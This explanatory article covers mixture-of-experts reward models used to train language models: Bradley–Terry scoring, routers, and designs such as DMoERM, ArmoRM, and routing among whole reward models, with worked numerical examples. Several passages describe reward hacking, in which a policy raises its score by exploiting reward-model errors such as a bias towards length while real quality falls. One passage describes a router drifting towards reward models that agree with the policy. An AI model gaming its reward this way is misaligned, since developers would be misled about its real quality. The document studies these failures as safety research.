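# Mixture-of-experts reward models: specialisation, interpretability and routing failures

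## Reward models, experts and routers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, a proxy for how much people would prefer that response. To train a language model, called the policy, developers have it generate responses, score them with the reward model, and use a training algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A mixture-of-experts reward model divides the scoring among several components, called experts, and adds a router, a small network that sets how much each expert counts for a given input.

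Researchers build mixture-of-experts reward models for two fairly separate reasons, accuracy and interpretability. A mixture may be more accurate because no single reward model seems to be best at everything. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes a model that ranks first overall on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and beats the runner-up on mathematics and safety, but loses to it on factuality. A mixture may also be easier to interpret. An ordinary reward model returns only a number, while a mixture also returns a set of weights, which partly show where the score came from if each expert has a distinct job. Most of the difficulty in the subject lies in whether that condition holds.

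### Scores from comparisons

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt x with two responses, one that an annotator chose (y_w) and one that the annotator rejected (y_l). To get from scores to choices, most reward models rely on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in work on paired comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two scores:

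P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

over the pairs. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. So the pairs that the model gets badly wrong dominate the training signal. Note also that only the difference enters. Add 100 to every score for one prompt and the loss does not move, so a score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 3 on a legal question need not mean the same thing.

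The labels are noisy. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) cites earlier studies in which human annotators agreed with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement is presumably carelessness, but some arises because one response is better in one respect and worse in another, and people weigh those respects differently. This is a large part of the case for having several experts.

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with a linear head. The linear head multiplies the network's internal representation of the text by a vector of coefficients to produce a score. The remaining pretrained layers are called the backbone.

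A finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy in small steps to raise the reward

r(x, y) − β log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

where p is the policy, p₀ is the policy before this training began, and β sets the size of a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In best-of-n selection there is no training at all: the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. This too moves the output away from what the policy would ordinarily write, by an amount that Quan computes with the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. At n = 60,000 that comes to about 10 nats. A reward model can also label pairs of the policy's own responses, which then serve as training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from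 comparisons without maximising a score; Wu and Lu use their models this way.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard recipe when ChatGPT appeared used the reward model as the target for the whole reinforcement learning stage. Later recipes for reasoning models focus more on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1's recipe, for instance, uses preference reward models alongside these problems in the last stage to refine the model.

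Both uses can amplify the reward model's mistakes. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting these mistakes while real quality stalls or falls. Quan notes that quality, as people would judge it, typically improves at first, then declines while the score keeps rising. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a familiar example in which policies write needlessly long answers because the reward model favours length regardless of quality. Because humans can't grade every step of training, experimenters commonly rescore the policy's outputs with a stronger reward model, called the "gold" model. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, treat a rising ordinary score with a falling gold score as the sign of reward hacking. However, the gold model can share errors with the model under test.

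### Mixing the scores

Suppose there are K experts, and expert k gives the response the score r_k(x, y). The router gives expert k the routing weight π_k(x), a share between 0 and 1, and the shares sum to 1. The mixture's score is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) r_k(x, y)

which is the form that Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, use. Their router ends in a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares summing to 1.

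One of their test prompts asks whether it is worth cracking garlic ten minutes before cooking for the sake of a chemical reaction. Their trained router put 0.877 of the weight on an expert that it mostly used for cooking questions, 0.123 on one that it mostly used for academic questions, and nothing on the other three. The example below applies those weights to invented scores for two hypothetical responses. Response A gives brisk kitchen advice, and response B carefully explains the chemistry.

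| | Routing weight | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking expert | 0.877 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.316 |
| Academic expert | 0.123 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.308 |
| Mixture | | 1.631 | 0.623 | 1.008 | 1.008 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.008 gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred response. The last column shows each expert's contribution contrast, which is its routing weight times the difference between its scores for the two responses. These contrasts add up to the mixture's lead. They explain the result better than the weights alone, because an expert with a small weight and a large score difference can affect the lead more than one with a large weight and a small difference. Here the academic expert has the larger score difference, but the cooking expert has enough weight to put A ahead. Swapping the two weights would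 reduce A's chance to 12% with no change in either expert. A leads only when the cooking expert's weight is above 0.625.

The formula specifies how to combine the experts at scoring time, but not how to train them. One option is to apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the mixed score. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead mixes the experts' preference probabilities.

Mixtures of experts are much older than reward models. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small networks together with a gating network, an early form of router, so that different experts would handle different training cases and learning one kind of case would not interfere with learning another. When trained to tell four vowels apart, their mixtures reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as single networks of similar size, with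 the same test accuracy (90%). All but 2 or 3 of the 4 or 8 experts in each mixture ended up with effectively zero weight. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the mixture a single layer inside a language model, with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which ran at each position in the text. Their largest mixture had 137 billion parameters. Here too the gating network tended to favour the same few experts, which then trained faster and so received still more weight.

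### Four things called experts

Between 1991 and 2017, the meaning of "expert" changed from a network that solves the whole task to a part of one layer. The literature on reward models uses the word in both senses and in two intermediate ones. The sense determines whether an expert produces its own score for a response and what information the router can use.

The smallest experts are linear heads on a frozen backbone, whose weights stay fixed while training fits the heads and the router. ArmoRM, the model of Wang, Xiong and colleagues, has 19 heads for rated qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The model of Wang, Mu and colleagues has between 5 and 20 heads with no assigned roles. In both designs, the heads take the backbone's representation of the prompt and response together as input, while the router takes only the representation of the prompt. The router's input adds almost no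 computation, because the backbone already processes the prompt before the response.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a pretrained network. In the common variety, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the extra weights for each matrix are the product of two thin matrices, so an expert takes up a small fraction of the space of a full copy. The reward model in *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) has one adapter that is always on and several others, from which the router picks one. The router takes as input a vector summarising the user's past choices, not the prompt or the response, so a given user gets the same adapter whatever the question. Quan's DMoERM trains an adapter for each of several capabilities, such as empathy in roleplay, and runs all of them. A small network then combines their internal representations, which come from the full text, so the response influences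 the combination.

In the 2017 tradition, the experts are feed-forward blocks. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains one such block, which processes tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. Fu and Xue copy that block eight times in the layers they convert, keep one copy always on, and use a router to choose among the other seven for every token. The response's tokens go through the routers as well as the prompt's, so each token has its own set of routing weights in each converted layer. Each expert outputs a vector that goes on to the next layer, not a score, so its output does not directly show which response it would rate higher. *PrefMoE* (2026) applies a related design outside language. It scores sequences of states and actions, uses attention modules as the experts, and has a router that takes the whole sequence under evaluation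 as input.

Finally, an expert can be a complete reward model. Wu and Lu keep a pool of existing models and call one of them for each preference pair. Their router reads the prompt and both responses because, in their view, whether a reward model judges a comparison correctly depends on the responses and the contrast between them. An earlier method, LASER, reads only the prompt and picks one model for a whole batch of prompts. DMoERM fits this category as well as the adapter one, because a frozen classifier sends the input to one of five task-specific models before any adapter runs. Quan's formula does not separate prompt from response in that input, but the request would normally determine the category (chitchat, roleplay, text creation and so on).

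A router that reads only the prompt gives both responses in a pair the same weights, so the contribution contrasts in the garlic example add up. The policy also can't change the weights by rewording its answer, except in long conversations, where its earlier answers become part of the prompt. If the response affects the routing, two answers to the same question may be scored by different mixtures of experts, and the policy gains some influence over which experts score it. Wu and Lu's design avoids the first problem by having one chosen model judge both responses. To make that choice, it represents the two responses by their sum and absolute difference, which don't depend on the responses' order.

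### Top-k and low-entropy routing

Papers describe routing as "sparse" in two different senses. In the first, top-k routing, the system computes only the k experts with the highest weights. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) writes the output as the sum of P_i(x) E_i(x) over the top k experts, where P_i is the softmax probability of expert i and E_i is its output. Top-k routing let Shazeer and colleagues use thousands of experts while computing only a few. Implementations differ slightly in how they weight the selected experts. With probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and k = 2, the formula above keeps 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 0.9. Shazeer and colleagues, and Fu and Xue, discard the other experts before applying the softmax, which gives 0.67 and 0.33.

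Low-entropy routing computes every expert but gives nearly all the weight to one or a few. Entropy here measures how spread out the weights are. Divided by log K, it runs from 0, when one expert has all the weight, to 1, when all K have equal shares. With five experts, the garlic prompt scores about 0.23; an even split between two of the five would score 0.43. Wang, Mu and colleagues add a penalty on this quantity to the training loss and call the result a "sparse MoE". Its average entropy on their first dataset is 0.157. They want sparsity to make the routing pattern readable. The model still computes every expert, and switching some off would save little, because a linear head is a single multiplication of two vectors and practically all the computing happens in the backbone. "Sparse" in a 2026 paper on reward models may therefore not mean a saving in computation.

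### Mixtures and ensembles

An ensemble also combines several reward models, but by a fixed rule that does not depend on what the input is about. Quan compares three such rules: the mean of the members' scores, the lowest score (worst case), and the uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance among members. In the garlic example, the mean is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, and the worst case is −1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The variance is 2.25 for A and 0.25 for B, so B, with the higher mean and lower variance, also has the higher uncertainty-weighted score. All three rules therefore favour B, whereas the mixture favoured A using the same two experts.

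The right verdict depends on whether the garlic question really is a cooking question, which an ensemble cannot take into account. Members of an ensemble normally do the same job and differ by chance. Quan's ensembles, for example, contain five models trained on identical data from different random seeds. Disagreement among them is a sign that some are wrong, so it makes sense to penalise it. Experts in a mixture are supposed to differ, and an expert's opinion may be worthless outside its specialty, so the same penalty would discourage the specialisation the mixture is designed for. Wu and Lu also point out that an ensemble of N complete reward models needs N calls for every comparison, while a router that selects one model needs only one. However, a mixture is arithmetically the same as a mean ensemble if its router gives every expert equal weight on every prompt.

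### What a shared backbone rules out

With linear heads there is a further limit, which a line of algebra shows. Write h(x, y) for the vector that the backbone produces from the prompt and response, and w_k for the coefficients of expert k, so that r_k(x, y) = w_k · h(x, y). Then

r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) [ w_k · h(x, y) ] = [ Σ π_k(x) w_k ] · h(x, y)

The bracket on the right is a vector of coefficients, so the mixture is one linear head whose coefficients change with the prompt. (If the heads also have constant terms, these add the same amount to both responses and cancel in any comparison.) This is an advantage over an ordinary head, which uses the same coefficients for every prompt. But for any single prompt, the mixture ranks responses exactly as some ordinary linear head would. If the backbone maps a sound proof and a subtly broken one to the same vector, every expert gives them the same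 score, so no routing can separate them.

A related limit does not depend on linearity. With prompt-only routing, the difference between the mixture's scores for two responses is a weighted average of the experts' score differences. If every expert scores the worse response higher, the mixture must too.

The closest evidence on how often experts make the same mistakes comes from ensembles. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning and others whose members also differ in pretraining, and found several real reward hacks that ensembling did not prevent. It criticises methods that account for the limited number of preference pairs but ignore uncertainty about the pretrained representations. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal account in which averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones, which models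 tuned from one base may well have. Linear heads on a frozen backbone share more than the members of any of those ensembles, since every layer below the last is the same network. In ArmoRM, and in the model of Wang, Mu and colleagues, that network had already been trained as a reward model before the experts were added, so the experts also inherit the features that training favoured. Adapters and feed-forward experts can at least alter the representation, though they start from one pretrained model. A pool of whole reward models with different pretraining is the most likely to contain one that is right where the others are wrong, but this helps only if the router picks it.

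## Experts whose roles are fixed in advance

A simple way to give experts distinct roles is to choose the roles first and train each expert on labels for its own. Two designs from 2024 did this. DMoERM divided the work by task and then by capability, and ArmoRM divided it among existing rating scales, such as honesty and verbosity. ArmoRM is no longer a strong reward model by current standards, and DMoERM's results come from a single, mostly Chinese dataset, but together they show fairly well what an assigned role provides. Routing among whole reward models is a related case. The experts are trained before the router exists, but someone still has to find out what each is good at.

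### DMoERM: one model per task, one adapter per capability

Quan separated tasks because training on one seemed to harm performance on another. The evidence comes from reward models that Quan trained on preference pairs from roleplay, chitchat and text creation, using each task alone and in combination with others. Quan then measured how often each model ranked unseen pairs the way people had.

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
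|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay only | 56.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Chitchat only | 52.4% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Text creation only | 50.8% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so adding the other two tasks removed more than two-thirds of the model's advantage on roleplay over guessing, even though the roleplay data were still in the training set.

Interference is probably not this strong in general. The models had 1.8 billion parameters and a few thousand examples per task, and they barely beat guessing to begin with. Quan's main results also suggest that mixing the tasks barely lowers average accuracy. Reward models trained on one category each average 58.3%, weighted by category size, while one model trained on all the data scores 58.2%.

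The second division, by capability, came from a small study of annotators. Quan split 200 pairs of text-creation responses into two groups. For one group, three annotators ranked the responses directly. For the other, they first judged five separate qualities, such as readability and logic, and then gave an overall preference. They agreed more often on the separate qualities than on a direct ranking, and judging those first raised overall agreement by about 5 percentage points while slowing the work by about 10%. Quan applied the same idea to the reward model, using one adapter for each capability. Roleplay has six capabilities, including empathy and richness of content, and the other four tasks have five or six each, for a total of 27 adapters.

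A frozen classifier picks the task model. Quan trains each task model in three phases:

1. Starting from a general reward model, Quan fine-tunes every parameter on 60% of the task's preference pairs. On roleplay, test accuracy levels off at 56%.
2. Each capability gets its own adapter and linear head. The labels come from ERNIE Bot, Baidu's chatbot, which compares the two responses on that capability alone. Quan queries it twice per pair, swapping the order, and keeps only the pairs on which it gives the same verdict both times. The roleplay adapters reach 80 to 86% accuracy on labels of this kind.
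3. Quan removes the heads, joins the adapters' internal vectors end to end, and trains a two-layer network to turn the result into one score. This phase uses the remaining 40% of the preference pairs and changes nothing except the new network. Roleplay accuracy peaks at 68%.

The 80 to 86% in the second phase mostly measures agreement with ERNIE Bot on pairs with the close calls removed. The rise from 56% to 68% is a large gain in agreement with people, but it's hard to tell how much of it comes from the mixture. ERNIE Bot is a much more capable judge than a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and training on its labels may have transferred some of that ability. Comparing the mixture with an ordinary reward model trained on ERNIE Bot's overall preferences would settle this, but Quan did not run that comparison.

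Across all categories, the full system scores 70.7%, compared with 58.2% for a single reward model, 62.4 to 62.6% for ensembles of five, and 62.3% for GPT-4 shown one worked example. Pairs of annotators agreed 74% of the time, so the full system had little room to improve. With a 14-billion-parameter backbone, it reached 73.2%. Most of the gain comes from the capability adapters, since the system still scores 67.0% without the task classifier. The remaining 3.7 points may not be due to separating the tasks, because the version without the classifier also uses one common list of five capabilities instead of tailored ones.

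Quan also tried to equalise the number of labels. Each pair needs five extra labels, so Quan trained the version without the classifier on a sixth of the data. It scored 64.1%, compared with 62.6% for the best ensembles trained on all the data. This comparison controls for the number of labels but not for their source.

Training took a lot of computing time and money for a model of this size. One task model took about 80 hours on an A100 graphics processor, roughly eight times as long as a single reward model, so five would take about 400 hours. ERNIE Bot's labels cost about $3,000, and Quan estimates that ChatGPT's would have cost ten times as much. But the roleplay model also stayed reliable for longer than the ensembles when a policy was optimised against it.

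### ArmoRM: nineteen ratings and a router

ArmoRM starts from the observation that preference pairs throw information away. Many datasets began as ratings, which their compilers later converted into pairs. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues went back to the ratings and trained one linear head to predict each kind, minimising the squared error

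Σ ( w_i · h(x, y) − rating_i )²

over whichever ratings a response has. Here h(x, y) is the backbone's vector for the prompt and response, as before, and w_i holds the coefficients of head i. The backbone is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that a team including four of ArmoRM's five authors had already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. Since it stays frozen, this stage is ordinary linear regression, and a standard statistics package solves it without a graphics processor.

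The 19 objectives come from eight datasets. Five are from HelpSteer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, rated by about 200 human annotators in the United States. Another five are from UltraFeedback, including honesty and truthfulness, rated by GPT-4. Five more concern code, one is a yes-or-no judgement of safety, and the other three are general quality scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescale all the scores to between 0 and 1. They keep near-duplicates separate because different judges applied different rubrics, so there are two helpfulness heads.

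The second step trains the router, which reads only the prompt. It uses roughly a million ordinary preference pairs and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the mixed score, while the heads and backbone stay fixed. Ratings between 0 and 1 often differ by only a few hundredths, so the loss multiplies the scores by a trained factor that starts at 100. At 100, a lead of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. This step takes less than ten minutes on one GPU.

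### The verbosity correction

Before the router could be useful, Wang, Xiong and colleagues had to deal with length. Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with the verbosity head, whatever their names. The router can't cancel this out, because its weights are never negative. So they subtract some verbosity from every objective:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbose

Each λ_i is set so that the corrected score r′_i has zero correlation with r_verbose across the responses in UltraFeedback. With Pearson correlation, λ_i would be Cov(r_i, r_verbose) / Var(r_verbose), the slope of a line that predicts objective i from verbosity. The paper instead uses Spearman's rank correlation, which has no such formula, so λ_i has to be found by numerical search.

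In the invented example below, the reward model compares a short answer with a long one. The router puts 0.7 of the weight on helpfulness (λ = 0.4) and 0.3 on correctness (λ = 0.2).

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness, raw | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Correctness, raw | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mixture, raw | 0.730 | 0.780 |
| Helpfulness, corrected | 0.58 | 0.50 |
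| Correctness, corrected | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Mixture, corrected | 0.628 | 0.542 |

The long answer leads by 0.05 before the correction and trails by 0.086 after it. The correction subtracts Σ π_i λ_i = 0.34 times the verbosity score from the mixture. The long answer's verbosity score is 0.40 higher, so its lead falls by 0.136.

This is a sensible fix, but only for an average bias. Each λ_i is the same for every prompt, so a given head penalises verbosity at the same rate whether the user wants a detailed tutorial or a phone number. Zero correlation across UltraFeedback doesn't ensure zero correlation on other data, or on a particular kind of question within UltraFeedback. And because the router's weights change with the prompt, the mixed score can still correlate with verbosity even when none of the individual head scores does.

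### ArmoRM's scores, then and now

On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses first, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. When Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced the router with a single set of learned weights for all prompts, the score fell to 84.9, so 4.1 of the 5.4 points gained over the Bradley–Terry model depend on changing the weights with the prompt. The router helped most in the harder categories, raising the score from 62.3 to 76.8 on difficult chat and from 92.5 to 97.3 on reasoning, with a small loss on easy chat.

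That result is good evidence for using a router but not for using named heads, because the named heads weren't compared with 19 unnamed heads trained on the same preference pairs.

RewardBench has since lost much of its value. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably raise scores on newer tests. One of those tests is the successor by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), *RewardBench 2*, in which a model has to pick the one correct response out of four on most questions. Guessing scores 25% there instead of 50%, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The table gives Liu and colleagues' figures for ArmoRM and two of their own models. (Their RewardBench figure for ArmoRM is slightly above the 89.0 in its own paper.)

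| Benchmark | ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 96.4 | 85.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 84.1 | 61.3 |
| PPE, human preference | 60.6 | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.6 | 83.4 | 68.3 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| RM-Bench | 69.2 | 92.8 | 74.4 |
| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 80.0 | 67.6 |
| Average | 67.4 | 85.8 | 70.9 |

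The Skywork models have a single head and use only the Bradley–Terry loss, but their training data is better. It consists of 26 million preference pairs, selected by a process in which people check some labels carefully and language models extend those judgements to the rest. Even the smallest model has a higher average than ArmoRM, with less than a tenth of the parameters. The quantity of data doesn't fully explain this. Liu and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, fewer than ArmoRM's router trained on, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

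These comparisons suggest that in 2025 a developer had more to gain from better labels than from dividing the scoring. They also count against Quan's worry about interference, at least for larger models with plenty of data, since one head handled chat, mathematics, code and safety together. They don't show that ArmoRM's design is worse, because none of them included rated heads trained on the newer data.

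Benchmark scores hint that the verbosity correction worked. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. On these it reports 43.3%, below chance, for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, apparently the model from which ArmoRM took its backbone. In a separate paper, Liu and colleagues report 55.8% for ArmoRM. On easy pairs, where style favours the better response, FsfairX scores 86.5% and ArmoRM 80.4%. We would expect this pattern if ArmoRM relies less on length. However, the two papers report different scores for models that both tested. InternLM2-20B-Reward scores 50.7% on hard pairs in one and 62.8% in the other, a gap about as large as ArmoRM's apparent improvement.

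ArmoRM's performance also varies with the model that wrote the responses. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), its average score was 0.655 on responses from Gemma 2 9B and 0.577 on responses from GPT-4o-mini. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes ArmoRM among the five reward models it evaluates.

### What a label guarantees

ArmoRM's heads are trained on labels and finished before the router's training starts, so the router cannot change what the honesty head predicts. Readers can tell the head's role from its labels instead of guessing it from the prompts on which it gets weight, and anyone who doubts the head can test it against fresh honesty ratings.

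Each head's name describes the ratings it was trained on, and the head is only as good as those ratings. ArmoRM's honesty head predicts the mark that GPT-4 would give for honesty under UltraFeedback's rubric. If GPT-4 marks confident falsehoods as honest, the head learns to do the same. Regression will also use any feature that helps predict the rating, including fluency or length. The strong correlation between most heads and verbosity is direct evidence of this. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report how well the whole model ranks responses, but not how accurately each head predicts ratings it has not seen.

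DMoERM has a similar problem with its labels. To save money, Quan gave ERNIE Bot only the last query and the two responses, although roleplay samples average more than five turns. One of the roleplay capabilities is how well a response reflects the relationship between the characters, and a judge probably can't assess that reliably from the last turn alone.

The router is a separate weakness, because in ArmoRM it learns from plain preferences. Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted safety to get a large weight on prompts that invite unsafe answers and a small one on mathematics problems, but the loss does not require this. The loss falls whenever the chosen response scores higher, so the router would give weight to the code-readability head on medical questions if that head happened to predict people's choices there.

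Overlapping heads make the weights even harder to interpret. If ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads gave identical scores, weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 would produce the same rankings and the same loss, so training could arrive at any of them. Depending on which it reached, a reader could conclude that the model follows human raters on helpfulness or that it follows GPT-4. The two heads are not identical, but the more similar their scores are, the less information the split between their weights provides.

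DMoERM has no weights to read inside a task model because the final network mixes the adapters' vectors freely. Quan suggests reattaching the heads from the second phase to see how a response scores on each capability. This could help find a weak adapter, but it does not explain the reward, which is not computed from those scores. A response might score well on empathy while the final network lowers the reward for the same features, and no contribution contrast would be available to reveal this.

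Another criticism, from Wang, Mu and colleagues, is that designs of this kind depend on costly extra annotation. That seems a fair criticism of DMoERM. ArmoRM was cheap because it reused existing ratings, but this limited its roles to what earlier projects had rated. Over a quarter of its heads concern code, and none concerns legal accuracy or humour.

### Routing among whole reward models

Wang, Mu and colleagues make the same complaint about Wu and Lu's method, but it applies less well there. Wu and Lu's experts are four small reward models that other groups had already released. The extra labels record which of the four was right on each pair, and anyone with ordinary preference labels can produce them by running the models.

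The router learns in two stages. In the first, Wu and Lu run all four models on 50,402 labelled pairs. They then apply the Bradley–Terry idea to the reward models themselves. A small language model turns the prompt and both responses into a vector h, each reward model n has a learned vector e_n, and the product s_n = h · e_n is its ability score for that pair. Whenever model n was right and model m was wrong, training reduces

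−log σ( s_n − s_m )

so that n's ability score rises relative to m's on similar pairs. Pairs that all four models got right, or all four got wrong, contribute nothing to this loss. A second set of outputs, which predicts separately whether each model will be right, lets the router learn from those too.

Wu and Lu tested this stage on unseen pairs, leaving out any that all four models got wrong, so a perfect router would score 100%.

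| | HelpSteer3, a source of the training data | RewardBench 2, new to the router |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Majority vote | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Best single model | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Router | 90.3% | 87.9% |

On familiar data, the router is far better than any model it chooses from. On new data, it judges only about 8 more pairs correctly than the best single model, out of 2,939. It scores 86.8% on mathematics, although one model in the pool scores 90.1%, and on precise instructions ("answer without the letter u") it does slightly worse than choosing at random. The right expert was always available, but the router failed to choose it on about one pair in eight.

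In the second stage, the router adapts while the policy trains. Wu and Lu treat each choice as a bandit problem, in which the router learns which model works best by trying them. The router keeps a probability distribution over each model's vector, initially centred on the e_n from the first stage. For every pair, it draws one vector per model from these distributions, picks the model whose vector gives the highest score, and then updates only that model's distribution. Because the draws are random, the router keeps trying models whose vectors are still uncertain. LASER's selection rule has no random draws, and in Wu and Lu's tests it often settled on one model after a few batches.

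Updating the router requires a signal of whether its choice was good, and no human provides one. Wu and Lu use the negative of the policy's DPO loss on the newly labelled pair. This measure is questionable because DPO loss is low when the label favours the response the policy has already shifted towards. If the policy's margin in favour of response A is 1, a reward model that picks A produces a loss of 0.31 and one that picks B produces 1.31, whichever response is better. The router could therefore learn to choose reward models that agree with the policy, even when their labels are wrong.

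Wu and Lu acknowledge the risk and give two replies. First, a flattering model can keep the loss low only on a narrow range of responses, so its loss should jump once labels from other models have moved the policy elsewhere. Second, good reward models tend to be consistent, which should lower their losses over a long run. Both replies are plausible, but Wu and Lu's simulation on RewardBench 2 supports them only modestly. A router that learned from this signal alone labelled 85.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 84.5% for choosing a model at random and 87.7% for using the best single model throughout. Adding the signal to the first stage raised accuracy from 87.9% to 88.2%.

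The policies trained on the resulting labels did improve. The first three columns below show the trained policy's percentage win rate against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4. The last two show accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.6 | 54.3 |
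| Best single model for each test | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| LASER | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| Router, first stage only | 61.6 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| Router, both stages | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

The full router scores highest on every test, beating the best single model by 0.4 to 2.5 points, and a developer could not have identified that model beforehand. Wu and Lu attribute the improvement to more accurate choices. That is probably true of the first stage on data like its training set. The explanation is less convincing for the second stage, which adds 0.5 to 1.8 points on these tests but only 0.3 points of labelling accuracy in the simulation. The policy may instead learn more easily from labels that suit it.

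All of these experiments use DPO, which only needs to know which of two responses is preferred. PPO needs a numerical score for each response, and two independently trained reward models can score responses on quite different scales. A router that switched between them would need to make their scores comparable. Wu and Lu do not test routing with PPO.

A router can also choose by confidence instead of by specialty. Xu et al. (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, pair a fast reward model with a slow, expensive language model judge. The reward model scores the pairs on which it is confident, and the judge handles the rest. At equal cost, this clearly outperformed sending random pairs to the judge. Such a router requires a reliable estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, but no information about what each scorer is good at.

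## Experts learned from plain comparisons

Most preference data record only which response won, with no rating, no criterion and usually nothing about the annotator. To get distinct experts out of such data, Shen and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of hidden subgroups. In their method, MiCRo, every label comes from one of K subgroups, and each subgroup has its own Bradley–Terry model. The dataset doesn't say which subgroup produced which label, so training has to infer the subgroups and their preferences together. (A second stage, which adapts the router to a particular user's wishes, needs some extra information.)

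### The mixture likelihood

Let Δ_k be expert k's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let p_k = σ(Δ_k) be the probability that subgroup k would make the recorded choice. If the label comes from subgroup k with probability π_k(x), the probability of the recorded choice is the weighted average of the p_k, and the loss for the pair is

loss = −log Σ π_k(x) σ(Δ_k)

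The experts are linear heads on a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, and the router is a small network that reads only the prompt. Shen and colleagues add a term that pushes the routing weights to be more equal. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, also fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, but it used the same mixture weights for every prompt.

The gradients show why this loss might produce distinct experts. Write S for the sum Σ π_j p_j. The derivative of p_k with respect to Δ_k is p_k(1 − p_k), so a training step pushes expert k's score difference upwards in proportion to

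π_k p_k (1 − p_k) / S = ρ_k (1 − p_k), where ρ_k = π_k p_k / Σ π_j p_j

By Bayes' rule, ρ_k is the probability that subgroup k produced the label, given the annotator's choice. The routing weight π_k is the same probability before the choice is known.

For the router, let g_k be the logit of expert k, meaning the number that enters the softmax. Raising g_k raises π_k at a rate of π_k(1 − π_k) and lowers every other π_j at a rate of π_j π_k. Adding up the effects on S gives a push on g_k of

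(π_k p_k − π_k S) / S = ρ_k − π_k

This is positive exactly when p_k is greater than S, so the router shifts weight towards the experts that predicted the choice better than the whole mixture did.

The alternative is to average the scores first and apply the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to the average, as ArmoRM does. With Δ̄ = Σ π_k Δ_k, the push on expert k's score difference becomes π_k(1 − σ(Δ̄)). The factor in brackets is the same for every expert, so the pushes differ only by the weights π_k. The push on the router logit becomes π_k(Δ_k − Δ̄)(1 − σ(Δ̄)).

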